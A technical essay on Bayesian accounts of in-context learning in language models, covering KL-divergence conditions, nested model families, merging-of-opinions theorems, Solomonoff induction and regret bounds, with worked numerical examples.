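Xie and colleagues tested the effect of example length on GPT-3 with a passage-completion task. Accuracy was 69.8% with five examples of 200 to 300 characters and 70.7% with five examples of 500 to 600 characters, even though the test passages were all short. Ten different short examples gave 71.4%, while repeating the same five short examples gave 69.6%. The improvement with longer examples fits the theory, but a gain of 0.9 points on one task is weak evidence for it.

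### Sentiment and inverted sentiment

Suppose that under a "sentiment" concept, each review comes with the correct label, "positive" or "negative", with probability 0.95. Under an "inverted sentiment" concept, that probability is 0.05. The reviews themselves have the same distribution under both concepts, and the prompt's examples start in the same way as documents do. The review then contributes nothing to the KL divergence, and the label contributes

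0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 0.9 ln 19 ≈ 2.65 nats.

This is well below the threshold of 5.075 nats, so Condition 1 fails. Longer reviews can't help, because both concepts give any review the same probability. With one label per example, the labels would have to be correct more than about 99.4% of the time to reach the threshold.

An unusual start to each review could satisfy Condition 1 without adding evidence about which concept is right. If every review in the prompt began in a hidden state that starts only one document in twenty, and its first token revealed this, KL_1 would add 3.00 nats for both concepts. The total would rise to 5.65 nats, which is enough to meet the condition.

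Now suppose that the joins between examples lower the prompt's probability by the same factor under both concepts. Each correct label then multiplies the odds in favour of the sentiment concept by 19, and each wrong label divides them by 19. Three examples add 7.95 nats to the log odds on average, which raises even odds to more than 2,000 to 1. In 86% of prompts all three labels are correct and the odds are 6,859 to 1. With one wrong label the odds are only 19 to 1, but the odds grow without limit as the prompt gets longer. The posterior can therefore concentrate quickly even when Condition 1, which is sufficient but not necessary, fails.

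Less favourable joins would reverse this result. If each line break favoured the inverted concept by 3.00 nats, as it favoured the trade directory earlier, it would outweigh the 2.65 nats that a label provides on average for the right concept, and in the long run the model would mislabel most reviews. The divergence is 2.65 nats in both cases, so a guarantee based on the divergence alone has to allow for the worst joins, as Condition 1 does.

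Theorems 2 and 3 don't help with this pair. Suppose the probability of a correct label could take any value between 0.05 and 0.95. The Fisher information of every token in the review would be zero, so γ would be infinite and Theorem 2 would give no bound. Theorem 3 would still apply, but it averages over positions. If the model adopted the inverted concept for reviews of 100 tokens, its error rate on labels would rise from 0.05 to 0.95. Averaged over the 100 positions from the second token to the label, the increase would be 0.009, far below the 0.32 that the theorem allows.

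Inverted labels are presumably rare in training text. If the prior favours ordinary sentiment by 10,000 to 1 and the joins between examples are harmless, a prompt with inverted labels needs about four examples on average to overcome the prior, while one with ordinary labels needs none.

### Families that contain each other

A prompt can also leave open which family of concepts to use when one family contains the other. For example, one family of coin-flipping processes has a single unknown bias, with all values equally probable. A second family has one bias after heads and another after tails, which are independent and again have all values equally probable. The second family contains every process in the first because its two biases can be equal, so if the true process is a fair coin, it belongs to both.

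A Bayesian compares families by their marginal likelihoods, where a family's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the data, averaged over the prior on its parameters. For h heads and t tails, the single-coin family gives the sequence probability h! t!/(h + t + 1)!. The two-bias family has one such factor for the flips that follow heads and another for those that follow tails.

Suppose 100 flips follow an initial one. Fifty of them come after heads and 50 after tails, and each group contains 25 heads. The best single coin and the best pair of biases then fit the data equally well, but the marginal likelihood of the single-coin family is 4.1 times that of the two-bias family. This ratio rises to 40 with 10,000 flips split in the same way, and to 400 with a million. Its natural logarithm is about ½ ln n − 0.92, where n is the number of flips after the first.

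The larger family gives the data less probability because it spreads its prior over all pairs of biases, and only nearly equal pairs fit the data. As n grows, the biases must agree to within about 1/√n to fit, so the share of well-fitting parameters shrinks faster in the larger family than in the smaller one. The same loss appears in the forecasts, which are slightly worse for the larger family because it has two biases to estimate, each from half the data. The excess loss is about 1/(2n) nats at the nth flip, and these losses add up to ½ ln n.

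The odds between the identical coins A and A′ never changed, because neither coin had parameters to learn. When two families both contain the truth, the odds between them depend on how much prior each puts near it. If the two-bias family gave 10% of its prior to pairs of equal biases, spread evenly over all values, the odds against it could never exceed 10 to 1.

If the data come from the larger family, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds the logarithmic penalty. Suppose heads has probability 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails. The two-bias family then fits better by 0.020 nats per flip. For roughly the first 50 flips, the penalty is larger and the single-coin family is typically ahead, although it is wrong. After 500 flips, the advantage in fit is about 10 nats and the penalty about 2.2, so the odds typically favor the larger family by around 2,500 to 1.

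If we treat each family as one concept by averaging over its parameters, the evidence per flip for the smaller family tends to zero, so it cannot meet any positive threshold per example. The posterior still settles on the smaller family when the data are one long run of flips, but in a prompt made of separate examples, small effects at the joins can reverse that preference. A thousand examples of ten flips provide about 3.7 nats in favour of the single-coin family. If each join favoured the larger family by just 0.01 nats, the joins would provide 10 nats in the other direction. Wrongly preferring the larger family would hardly affect the forecasts, because by then its two biases would be estimated as nearly equal.

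### Do transformers choose the smaller family?

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) trained small transformers on sequences built from three possible tokens. Each sequence came from a new random Markov chain, whose next token depended on either the previous token (order 1) or the previous three (order 3). Both orders were equally common, and each row of transition probabilities came from a flat prior. The main experiment used sequences of 300 tokens.

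To see which order a model was using, they compared its forecast with the frequencies in the prompt. Order-1 frequencies are based on what followed each earlier occurrence of the last token, and order-3 frequencies on what followed each earlier occurrence of the last three tokens in sequence. After enough training, the model's forecasts were closest to the order-1 frequencies on new order-1 chains and to the order-3 frequencies on new order-3 chains. A model trained on orders 1 and 2 also used the right order.

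Deora and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. With V tokens, a chain of order s has V^s(V − 1) free parameters, and each adds a penalty of ½ ln T nats for a sequence of length T. For V = 3, an order-1 chain has 6 parameters and an order-3 chain has 54, so the larger family's penalty is greater by 24 ln T nats, or about 137 nats at T = 300.

That figure is far too high. The approximation penalises each parameter as if all 300 tokens helped to estimate it, but the tokens are split among 27 possible three-token contexts, so each context occurs only about 11 times. If the contexts occurred equally often, the exact marginal likelihoods would favour the order-1 family by about 29 nats on average. That is still overwhelming evidence, so the conclusion holds for these sequences, but the approximation is a poor guide to how short a prompt could be.

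Another model, trained on chains of orders 1 and 3 with sequences of 400 tokens, was also tested on orders 2 and 4, which it had not seen. At a prompt length of 300, Deora and colleagues measured the relative gap between the best-matching frequencies and the second best. The gap was 1.618 for order-1 chains and 1.074 for order-3 chains, but only 0.107 for order-2 chains, where the two closest matches were the order-2 and order-3 frequencies. On order-4 chains, the model used order-3 frequencies. It could choose between the orders in its training data, but didn't reliably apply the same method to order 2.

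Models that saw only order-3 chains in training didn't switch to order-1 frequencies when given order-1 chains. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a predictor whose prior includes only the larger family has no smaller one to select. The result also limits a more general claim by Elmoznino and colleagues that the next-token loss favors learners that fit simple models to the data in the prompt. The loss is averaged over the training tasks, so it needn't produce a preference for a simpler family when none of those tasks were drawn specifically from it.

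In linear regression, choosing the smaller family can change the predictions a great deal. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on noise-free tasks in which either all d input features affected the output or only the first half did. With 20 features, 15 examples from a half-feature task determine its ten coefficients exactly. Infinitely many sets of 20 coefficients also fit those examples, but they give different predictions. The transformers' predictions were close to those of the ten-coefficient solution. The evidence for the smaller family is much stronger than logarithmic here, because if all 20 features mattered, there would be zero probability of ten coefficients exactly fitting more than ten noise-free examples.

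They also gave GPT-4 prompts that fitted two rules for strings of five to seven bits: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three particular bits. When the rules disagreed on a new string, GPT-4 followed the copying rule. This is weaker evidence for a Bayesian preference for smaller families, because neither rule contains the other and neither has parameters to learn. Both rules give every label in the prompt probability 1, so the examples don't change the odds between them, as with the identical coins. The result does suggest that GPT-4 starts out favouring the copying rule.

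In finite families the preference for the smaller one can grow much faster. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, compare the 16 rotations of 16 symbols, which add a fixed number modulo 16, with all 16! one-to-one mappings. One example fits both families equally well, since some rotation connects any given input and output. If a second example fits the same rotation, the odds in favour of the rotations are 15 to 1, and after a third they are 15 × 14 = 210 to 1. The two families give different probabilities for the rotation's answer, so we can infer from a model's forecast how much weight it gives each family. With ordinary numbers as tokens, a transformer of 2.8 million parameters matched the exact posterior for the family with an average error of 0.04.

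The same network failed when each sequence used a new random labelling of the symbols and gave their order in a header. The average error in its posterior was 0.92, and models with up to 316 million parameters forecast hardly any better. The evidence was as strong as before, because the header provides all the information an exact Bayesian needs. Dalal and colleagues found that a network could learn to read the header when that was its only task, but largely failed to combine this reading with the addition. The error under new labellings was only 0.003 when the smaller family consisted of mappings that swap symbols in pairs, which a network can recognise without arithmetic.

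*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) compared transformers with the exact Bayesian average over three families of Markov chains with 64 tokens. After four tokens, the log loss of two-layer models was about 0.019 bits higher than that of the exact average, and the log loss of four-layer models was 0.005 and 0.003 bits higher in two runs. Four tokens are too few to show whether a model ends up with the right family, but the models were already weighting the families' forecasts almost correctly while the family was still uncertain.

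## Merging of opinions: predictions that converge without identification

The exact Bayesian average that Feder and Urbanke used as their benchmark can predict well even if the data never show which concept in the family generated them. If the average includes the true concept, its total expected loss from not knowing which concept is true never exceeds a fixed limit. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't compare the true concept with any alternative.

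### The ln(1/w) bound

Let μ be the process that generates the text, and let ξ be a mixture that gives μ a weight of w > 0. The probability of a string x under ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w μ(x). Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x) for every string x,

which is the domination property introduced earlier. It follows that, for every string that μ can produce,

ln [μ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w).

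Now average both sides over strings of n tokens drawn from μ. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over such strings, which is again a sum with one term per token:

Σ E[d_t] ≤ ln(1/w), summed over t from 1 to n.

Here d_t is the KL divergence from μ's forecast of token t to ξ's forecast, given the same earlier tokens. No term is negative and the right side doesn't depend on n, so the total never exceeds ln(1/w), however large n gets.

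This total is the expected regret of the mixture, the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows μ. With five equally weighted concepts, it is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, over a text of any length. Pinsker's inequality implies that d_t is at least 0.02 nats whenever the two forecasts differ by at least 0.1 in the probability of some event, so the expected number of tokens at which this happens is at most about 80. The sum of the d_t is also finite with probability 1, so d_t tends to zero and the two forecasts converge.

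The proof drops every term of the mixture except the one for μ, so it holds whether the other four concepts are very different from μ, slightly different, or identical to it.

A formula in Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains why identification doesn't matter here. The posterior weight of μ after the string x is w μ(x)/ξ(x), so

ln [μ(x) / ξ(x)] = ln [posterior weight of μ / prior weight of μ].

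The expected regret so far therefore equals the expected rise in the log posterior weight of the true process. The regret is zero if the data give no information about which concept is right, because the posterior doesn't move, and ln(1/w) if they identify the right concept with certainty, because its weight rises from w to 1.

The bound limits the total regret but not when it occurs. Suppose there are two concepts, each with prior probability ½. One always produces heads, and the other produces heads for a million tosses and then only tails. If the first is true, its posterior probability stays at ½ for the first million tosses, and the forecasts are perfect. The forecast for the next toss gives heads a probability of ½, so the whole regret of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, occurs on that toss.

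### From log loss to wrong answers

Xie and colleagues' theorem is about the error rate of a predictor that always picks the most probable answer. The ln(1/w) bound also limits the number of extra errors. The simplest case is when there are only two possible tokens and μ always gives the likelier one a probability of at least ½ + ε.

The mixture makes extra errors, on average, only when it prefers the less likely token. If the likelier token then has probability ½ + m, this choice adds 2m to the expected number of errors. The mixture gave that token a probability of at most ½, so d_t is at least 2m² nats. Each expected extra error therefore accounts for at least m nats of a total that is at most ln(1/w), and m is at least ε. Leike proves the resulting bound of ln(1/w)/ε expected extra errors. With five equally weighted concepts, and a likelier token that always has probability at least 0.6,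 the mixture makes at most about 16 more errors in expectation than someone who knows μ, however long the sequence.

If μ's probabilities can be arbitrarily close to even, the number of extra errors may keep growing. Leike's general bound on the extra errors is 2D + 2√(2DE), where D is the total KL divergence and E is the expected number of errors by someone who knows μ. If E is 400 in 1,000 predictions, the five-concept mixture is expected to make at most 75 more errors. If E is 4,000 in 10,000 predictions, the limit is 230, so the limit on the extra error rate falls from 7.5% to 2.3%.

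The argument is simpler for a deterministic process. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong token, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½, so ξ(x) falls by at least half. Since ξ(x) never falls below w, there are at most log₂(1/w) errors. For five equally weighted concepts, that means at most two errors, because log₂ 5 is about 2.32.

### Agreement about the next token and about the whole future

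The bound concerns forecasts of one token at a time. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two forecasters can also come to agree about everything that remains to happen. Their theorem requires μ to be absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, which means that any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Then, with probability 1 under μ,

sup |ξ(A | first t tokens) − μ(A | first t tokens)| → 0 as t → ∞,

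where the supremum is over all events A, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. This is strong merging. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes the theorem in terms of two agents with different priors who observe the same data, and adds that if each agent's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, both expect to agree in the end.

The theorem holds because, under its premise, the likelihood ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) converges to a finite positive number. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the two distributions must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next, because otherwise later data would change the ratio again.

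Domination implies absolute continuity, because an event with probability zero under ξ can have probability at most 0/w = 0 under μ. The converse is false. Leike gives the example of a process that produces 1 with probability ⅔ until the first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin. A forecaster who assumes a fair coin throughout doesn't dominate this process, because the probability they assign to a run of ones is too small by a factor that grows without limit as the run gets longer. But a 0 eventually arrives with probability 1, and from then on the forecasts are identical. The expected regret is 0.057 nats per token for an average of three tokens, or 0.17 nats in total.

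Agreement about the next token is a weaker property. In *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, Kalai and Lehrer (1992; final version 1994) were interested in infinitely repeated games, where players need to predict each other's next moves. In weak merging, the two forecasters agree in the limit about any fixed number of coming tokens, and this holds if their one-step forecasts converge.

Leike's example of ravens shows how much the two properties can differ. Suppose every raven is black and a forecaster uses the flat prior over biases from the earlier coin example. After a thousand black ravens, the forecast that the next one is black is 1,001/1,002, about 0.999, and it tends to 1. Yet the probability that all future ravens are black stays at zero after any number of observations, because the flat prior gives no weight to a bias of exactly 1. If we instead put 1% of the prior on "all ravens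 are black" and 99% on the flat prior, a thousand black ravens raise the probability of the universal claim to 0.91. This mixture dominates the true process and merges strongly with it.

A still weaker property allows occasional lapses. Lehrer and Smorodinsky call it almost weak merging in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996). Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a forecaster is certain of heads except on tosses 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when the forecast is ½. The forecasts never converge, but the share of tosses with lapses tends to zero. Total regret grows by 0.69 nats with each lapse, without limit, although the average per toss tends to zero.

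| Kind of merging | What the forecasters come to agree on | A sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | every event in the whole future | μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ |
| Weak | the next token, or any fixed number of tokens | the ratio of their probabilities for the token that actually occurs tends to 1 |
| Almost weak | the same, except at a vanishing share of positions | ln [μ(x)/ξ(x)] grows more slowly than the number of tokens |

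Each kind implies the ones below it. For binary sequences, a theorem in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) makes the relation between the first two more exact. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is 2 minus twice the overlap defined earlier for coins. If both processes give every finite string positive probability, μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ exactly when, with probability 1 under μ, the squared distances between their one-step forecasts have a finite sum. Weak merging requires only that the distances tend to zero. The theorem extends the earlier test for independent coin tosses to processes with any kind of dependence.

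### The coin pairs again

The table shows what happens to the forecasts for the pairs of coins from the discussion of likelihood ratios. The fair coin is the true one, and the mixture gives each coin a weight of ½.

| Rival's probability of heads on toss t | Posterior probability of the fair coin | Mixture's total expected regret | Do the two coins' own forecasts merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | stays at ½ | 0 | identical from the start |
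| 1/2 + 1/(4t) | settles strictly between 0 and 1 | about 0.05 nats | strongly |
| 1/2 + 1/(4√t) | tends to 1, very slowly | 0.69 nats | only weakly |
| 0.6 | tends to 1 exponentially | 0.69 nats | no |

The mixture merges strongly with the fair coin in every row, and its regret never exceeds ln 2. The regret is highest for the two rivals that the data eventually rule out. With the second rival, the uncertainty never goes away but hardly affects predictions. After a hundred tosses, the two coins' probabilities for any event in the whole remaining future differ by at most 0.025.

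The third row shows the difference between strong and weak merging. After a million tosses, the odds in favour of the fair coin are typically only about 6 to 1, so the rival still has a weight of 0.14. The rival's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.50025, so the mixture's forecast for that toss is off by less than 0.00004, which is small enough to ignore. But the mixture can be off by 0.14 for events in the infinite future, because some of these events have probability 1 under one coin and 0 under the other.

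A wrong concept can stay more probable than the true one forever without making predictions worse. In the earlier example, where the true concept picks its coin at random, the odds can settle at 2 to 1 in favour of a rival that always flips a fair coin. By then, both concepts give heads a probability at or very near ½, so the mixture does too.

### Solomonoff's universal mixture

The premise that the mixture includes the true process is easier to accept if the mixture includes a great many processes. Ray Solomonoff proposed an extreme version in 1964. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, which reads bits from one tape and writes symbols on another without ever erasing them. Supply its input by tossing a fair coin. The universal mixture M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

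M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is "minimal" if no shorter initial part of it already produces x (Neth, 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Including only minimal programs in the sum avoids counting the same coin tosses twice. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs contribute most of the sum.

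M is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution, because the probabilities of the possible continuations of x can add up to less than M(x). This happens because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. M is also lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can produce increasing approximations that converge to M(x). But no algorithm can compute how close these approximations are, so M can't be computed to arbitrary accuracy.

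M is also a Bayesian mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes every computable probability distribution. According to Leike, who credits the result to Wood and colleagues, the weight of each semimeasure ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. The proof of the ln(1/w) bound still works, because the KL divergence remains non-negative when the second distribution sums to less than 1. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, the total expected regret is at most K(μ) ln 2, or 693 nats for a process whose shortest description is 1,000 bits.

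Leike derives two corollaries for any computable process μ. The first is that M merges strongly with μ. The second is that the expected number of extra errors is at most

K(μ) ln 4 + √(2 E K(μ) ln 16),

with E again the expected number of errors by someone who knows μ. If the description takes 1,000 bits and that person makes 400,000 errors in a million predictions, M makes at most about 48,500 more.

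If the sequence is deterministic and a program of 1,000 bits generates it, the halving argument gives at most 1,000 errors in total, but they may be spread over a very long time. M always assigns some probability to a program that copies the sequence up to position t and then changes the next symbol. Such a program needs to specify t, which takes few bits if t is a number such as 10¹⁰⁰. The probability M gives to a wrong next symbol therefore rises again at positions with short descriptions, and no computable function bounds how quickly it goes to zero. Leike's lower bound on this probability can't hold at every position, as stated, because the probabilities would then add up to infinity, whereas the bound on total log loss keeps their sum finite. A similar lower bound that uses the description length of t itself avoids the contradiction.

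### Hypotheses that never separate

The universal mixture includes many hypotheses that cannot be told apart with any amount of data. For example, adding an instruction with no effect to a program gives a longer program with the same output. If the new program is ten bits longer, its prior weight is 1/1,024 of the original's, and that ratio never changes, as with the identical coins A and A′. The two programs could therefore never satisfy Condition 1 as separate concepts.

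Such copies don't harm prediction because they make the same forecasts. They can even help, because the w in the bound can be the total prior weight of all hypotheses that share μ's distribution. More copies of the truth therefore give a smaller upper bound on the regret. Someone who wanted to identify a concept could merge all the copies into one hypothesis, but no general algorithm can decide whether two programs have the same output.

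Merging the copies would still not allow the posterior to concentrate on μ. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture. By Leike's formula, the posterior weight of that hypothesis after any string x is

w(M) M(x) / M(x) = w(M),

where w(M) is its prior weight. This never changes, whatever the data. The posterior probability of μ therefore can't rise above 1 − w(M), and an argument that relied on posterior concentration would fail for every computable process. The predictions converge anyway, because the hypothesis M learns to forecast like μ too.

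### Which individual sequences

Blackwell and Dubins prove that forecasts merge with probability 1 under μ, so they can still fail to merge on some sequences. Suppose μ is a fair coin and the other forecaster gives equal weight to a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. If every toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at ½ under μ but tends to 1 for the other forecaster. The theorem still holds, because a fair coin has zero probability of landing heads forever.

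Huttegger and colleagues describe the sequences on which merging does occur. They take a computable process μ that gives every finite binary string positive probability, and compare its one-step forecasts with those of every other such process whose total expected KL divergence from μ is finite. By the ln(1/w) bound, any computable mixture that gives μ positive weight meets this requirement. Their main theorem is that the divergences d_t along a sequence have a finite sum for all of these forecasters if and only if the sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ.

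A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm can carry out. Such a test is an algorithm that lists strings at levels n = 0, 1, 2, ..., where the sequences that begin with a string on level n have a total probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a string from every level. For a fair coin, the sequence of all heads fails the test whose level n contains only the string of n heads. If the forecasters' total expected divergence must be computable as well as finite, the theorem gives the larger set of Schnorr random sequences, which only have to pass tests where each level's total probability is computable.

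The proof splits the log-likelihood ratio into a part that behaves like a fair game and a part that never decreases, whose increments are the d_t. For a sequence that isn't random, Huttegger and colleagues construct a computable forecaster whose d_t add up to infinity along it. The forecasts may still approach each other, since the d_t can tend to zero even when their sum is infinite.

Their theorem doesn't cover Solomonoff's M, which isn't computable. Nobody has found an exact description of the sequences on which M's predictions converge. The predictions are known not to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences, although the sequences on which convergence fails have a total probability of zero under μ.

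### When the true process is missing

Without absolute continuity, there is a positive probability under μ that strong merging fails and the largest disagreement about the future tends to 1, by a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that Neth cites. Forecasts of single tokens can still converge in this case. For example, the fair coin and its rival with bias 1/(4√t) disagree completely about the infinite future, but their forecasts for the next toss converge.

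Even the universal mixture M can't merge strongly with some simple processes. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability r, where r can be any real number from 0 to 1. The events "the long-run frequency of heads is r" are mutually exclusive for different r, so M can give positive probability to only countably many of them. For any other r, M gives probability zero to an event that has probability one under the coin, so it can't merge strongly with the coin. The same argument holds for any forecaster. Leike applies it to every coin with an incomputable bias, which is slightly too broad, because an algorithm can toss coins whose biases approach certain incomputable numbers, and M then gives the corresponding frequency positive probability.

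M nevertheless predicts such coins well on average. For any rational number q, it includes a coin with bias q, and a small extension of the earlier proof gives

regret over n tosses ≤ K(coin q) ln 2 + n KL(coin r ‖ coin q).

When we divide by n, the first term vanishes as n grows, and the second can be made as small as we like by choosing q close enough to r. The average regret therefore tends to zero, and Leike concludes that M merges almost weakly with the coin. This argument relies on hypotheses very close to the truth, and such hypotheses would violate Condition 1.

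Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves that for any forecasting method, the processes it learns to predict form a meagre set (a countable union of nowhere dense sets). In this topological sense, every method fails far more often than it succeeds. This is true for strong merging, one-step forecasts and forecasts with rare lapses. The result rules out a guarantee of success that makes no assumption about the source of the data. It doesn't show that M would fail in practice, because a meagre set can still contain every process that anyone is likely to meet.

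The more pressing problem is that a mixture of ordinary documents doesn't dominate the process that generates prompts, so the ln(1/w) bound doesn't apply to them.

### The choice of universal machine

The definition of M depends on which universal computer runs the programs. Neth considers a string of ten zeros. On a natural machine, "print zeros forever" has a shorter program than "print ten zeros and then ones", so we would expect M to predict another zero. But we can build a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones. That sequence has a weight of at least ½, so after ten zeros M gives a one a probability of at least ½.

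Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of universal machine stops mattering in the long run. Neth derives this from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, using the fact that the mixtures for any two universal machines dominate each other. However, he applies the theorem to versions of M rescaled into proper probability distributions, and mutual dominance holds for the original versions but might not survive rescaling. A safer argument is available when the data come from a computable process. Rescaling only raises the probability of each string, so the rescaled versions for both machines still dominate that process. Both therefore merge with it, and hence with each other.

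How long this takes depends on the machines. A program for one machine can run on another if a fixed translation program is added in front of it, so changing machines changes K(μ) by at most the length of the translation program. If that length is 1,000 bits, the bound on expected regret can rise by 693 nats, about 430 times the bound for five equally weighted concepts. The translation program is finite for any two machines, but its length has no upper bound across all pairs.

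## Guarantees for in-context prediction that need no distinguishable concepts

Applying the ln(1/w) bound to in-context learning requires an assumption that links prompts to training documents closely enough for the mixture to dominate the process that generates prompts. The simplest such assumption is that a prompt is just another training document.

### Prompts that follow the pretraining model

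*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this assumption. In its model, a concept generates a sequence of inputs and responses, such as "Cats are" and "animals". Each pretraining sequence comes from a concept drawn from the prior, and a prompt is another sequence of the same kind. A model that fits the pretraining distribution exactly therefore predicts each response with the posterior predictive, which the paper calls Bayesian model averaging.

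These guarantees bound regret on the responses only, relative to the concept that best predicted them in hindsight. With a uniform prior over N concepts, the average regret over t examples is at most (ln N)/t. For five concepts, that is 0.16 nats per example after ten examples and 0.016 after a hundred. This is the ln(1/w) bound with w = 1/N, divided by the number of examples, so it doesn't depend on how much the concepts differ.

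The result depends on where the inputs come from. Zhang and colleagues' forecast formula weights the concepts by the earlier examples and ignores the new input, which is correct only if inputs carry no evidence about the concept. If they carry evidence and the true concept generated them, the bound still holds on average, because the expected evidence favours the true concept. The bound can fail if something other than the true concept determined part of the prompt.

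For example, Zhang and colleagues leave out delimiters and remark that their results extend to prompts that have them. The results do extend to a delimiter that has the same probability under every concept, like the semicolon in the biography example, but not to the line breaks there, which pushed the forecast probability of a nationality towards 0.1 instead of 0.8. With those line breaks, the regret on the responses approaches ln 8, or 2.08 nats, per example, so its average doesn't vanish.

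For a trained transformer, the guarantee explicitly assumes that no prompt is more than κ times as probable in use as it is under the pretraining distribution. This is domination with w = 1/κ. Up to constants, the average regret over T examples is then at most 1/T plus κ times the pretraining error. In the biography example, no concept gives a line break a probability above 0.2, so κ must be at least 5ⁿ for a prompt of n examples, or about 9.8 million for ten. Even with a pretraining error of one in a million, the bound would be roughly 10 nats per response, which is too large to be useful.

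Zhang and colleagues again need a distinguishability condition when they allow wrong responses in the prompt. The KL divergence between θ* and every other concept, per input and response, must exceed 2 ln(1/p), where p is the smallest probability that any concept gives any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this threshold is at least 21.6 nats. As with the delimiters, the margin is needed because the posterior must concentrate on θ* given data that θ* didn't generate.

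Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, treat the concept as a random draw from the prior and average over all the concepts it might be. The expected log loss per token of the best possible predictor, over a document of T tokens, is then exactly

H(document | θ)/T + I(document; θ)/T.

The first term is the loss of someone who knows the concept. The second is the mutual information between the document and the concept θ (the expected number of nats the document reveals about θ), divided by the document's length. It is the average over concepts of the regret that Leike's formula expressed as an increase in log posterior weight.

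Because this is an equality, it shows how much indistinguishable concepts add to the error. The identical coins A and A′ add nothing, since the flips carry no information about which coin is in use. For N concepts, the information can't exceed ln N, even if the document isn't enough to identify the right one. Jeon and colleagues apply this to documents from a mixture of N transformers. With a million transformers, the excess loss is at most 13.8 nats in total, or 0.014 nats per token over a context of a thousand tokens.

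The result also holds when concepts vary continuously. For a coin with a flat prior over its bias, the information that the flips give about the bias grows without limit but slowly, from about 1.9 nats after 100 flips to 4.2 after 10,000, so the excess loss per flip falls from 0.019 to 0.0004. In general, Jeon and colleagues bound the excess loss by the information in a rough description of θ, divided by T, plus the loss from using that description in place of θ. Concepts very close to the true one help, because a rough description is then enough.

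Jeon and colleagues also make an assumption about the prompt, that the text in the context is one more document from the source of the pretraining corpus and no longer than the others. They need no condition on how quickly the influence of earlier text in a document fades, and they call the conditions in earlier theories, including that of Xie and colleagues, contrived. Their bound is an average over the prior, so a task behind one document in a billion could add as much as 20.7 nats of loss and hardly affect the average.

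### A grammar that can repeat an operation

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) derives the link between prompts and documents from the structure of language. Writers often apply one operation to several things in a row, as in a list of countries with their capitals. A source of documents that can repeat an operation in this way can also produce text that resembles a prompt.

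Hahn and Goyal's documents are about a finite set of objects, such as countries and cities. A probabilistic context-free grammar first builds a derivation tree for each document. Such a grammar is a finite list of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols and has a fixed probability. A second step, the yield, turns the tree into text. In a plain context-free grammar, the yield reads off the ends of the branches in order. In Hahn and Goyal's version, which they call a compositional attribute grammar, a node can also pass objects to its branches, so that one branch names a country and the next names that country's capital. A node can also repeat a branch with different objects.

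The description length D of a tree is its number of nodes. If every rule has a probability of at least 0.05, each node adds at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the tree's negative log probability, so a tree of ten nodes has a probability of at least e⁻³⁰. Let ρ be the maximum that one node can add. In one of Hahn and Goyal's examples, the operation "capital of" takes two nodes.

The iteration complexity, R_n, measures how many more nodes it takes to apply an operation to n different objects than to apply it once. With a rule that loops over at least n objects, chosen at random, R_n is 1. If the number of repetitions N is random, then

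R_n ≤ 1 + (1/ρ) ln [1/P(N ≥ n)].

R_n therefore also counts the cost of long lists being rare.

A prompt consists of n different objects x₁, …, x_n, each followed by the value of a function φ and a separator. At each length, the predictor chooses the answer that is most probable given the prompt so far. Hahn and Goyal's Theorem 1 states that the expected number of wrong answers, summed over all n lengths and averaged over the choice of objects, is

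O(R_n + D(φ)),

where D(φ) is the description length of the function. The hidden constants depend on the grammar's rules, the separator and the average length of a document. They don't depend on φ, on n or on how many objects there are.

### From description length to a number of errors

The proof has three steps, and no step compares φ with a rival function.

1. Build a tree for the prompt. A single example (an object, its value under φ and the separator) needs at most D(φ) + 3 nodes, and repeating it for n objects adds R_n.
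2. Turn the number of nodes into a probability. For every correctly completed prompt, the predictor's probability is at least e^(−C) times the probability under the process that picks n different objects at random and labels them with φ, where C = ρ(R_n + D(φ) + 3 + a) + ln(1/u) + ln(2 + L). Here a is the number of nodes it takes to place the list in a full document, u is the chance that the document then includes it, and L is the average length of a document.
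3. Apply domination. The total expected regret on the prompt is at most C. The part of it that comes from predicting the objects can't be negative, so the answers alone cost at most C nats. By the halving argument for deterministic processes, each wrong answer costs at least ln 2, so the expected number of errors is at most C/ln 2.

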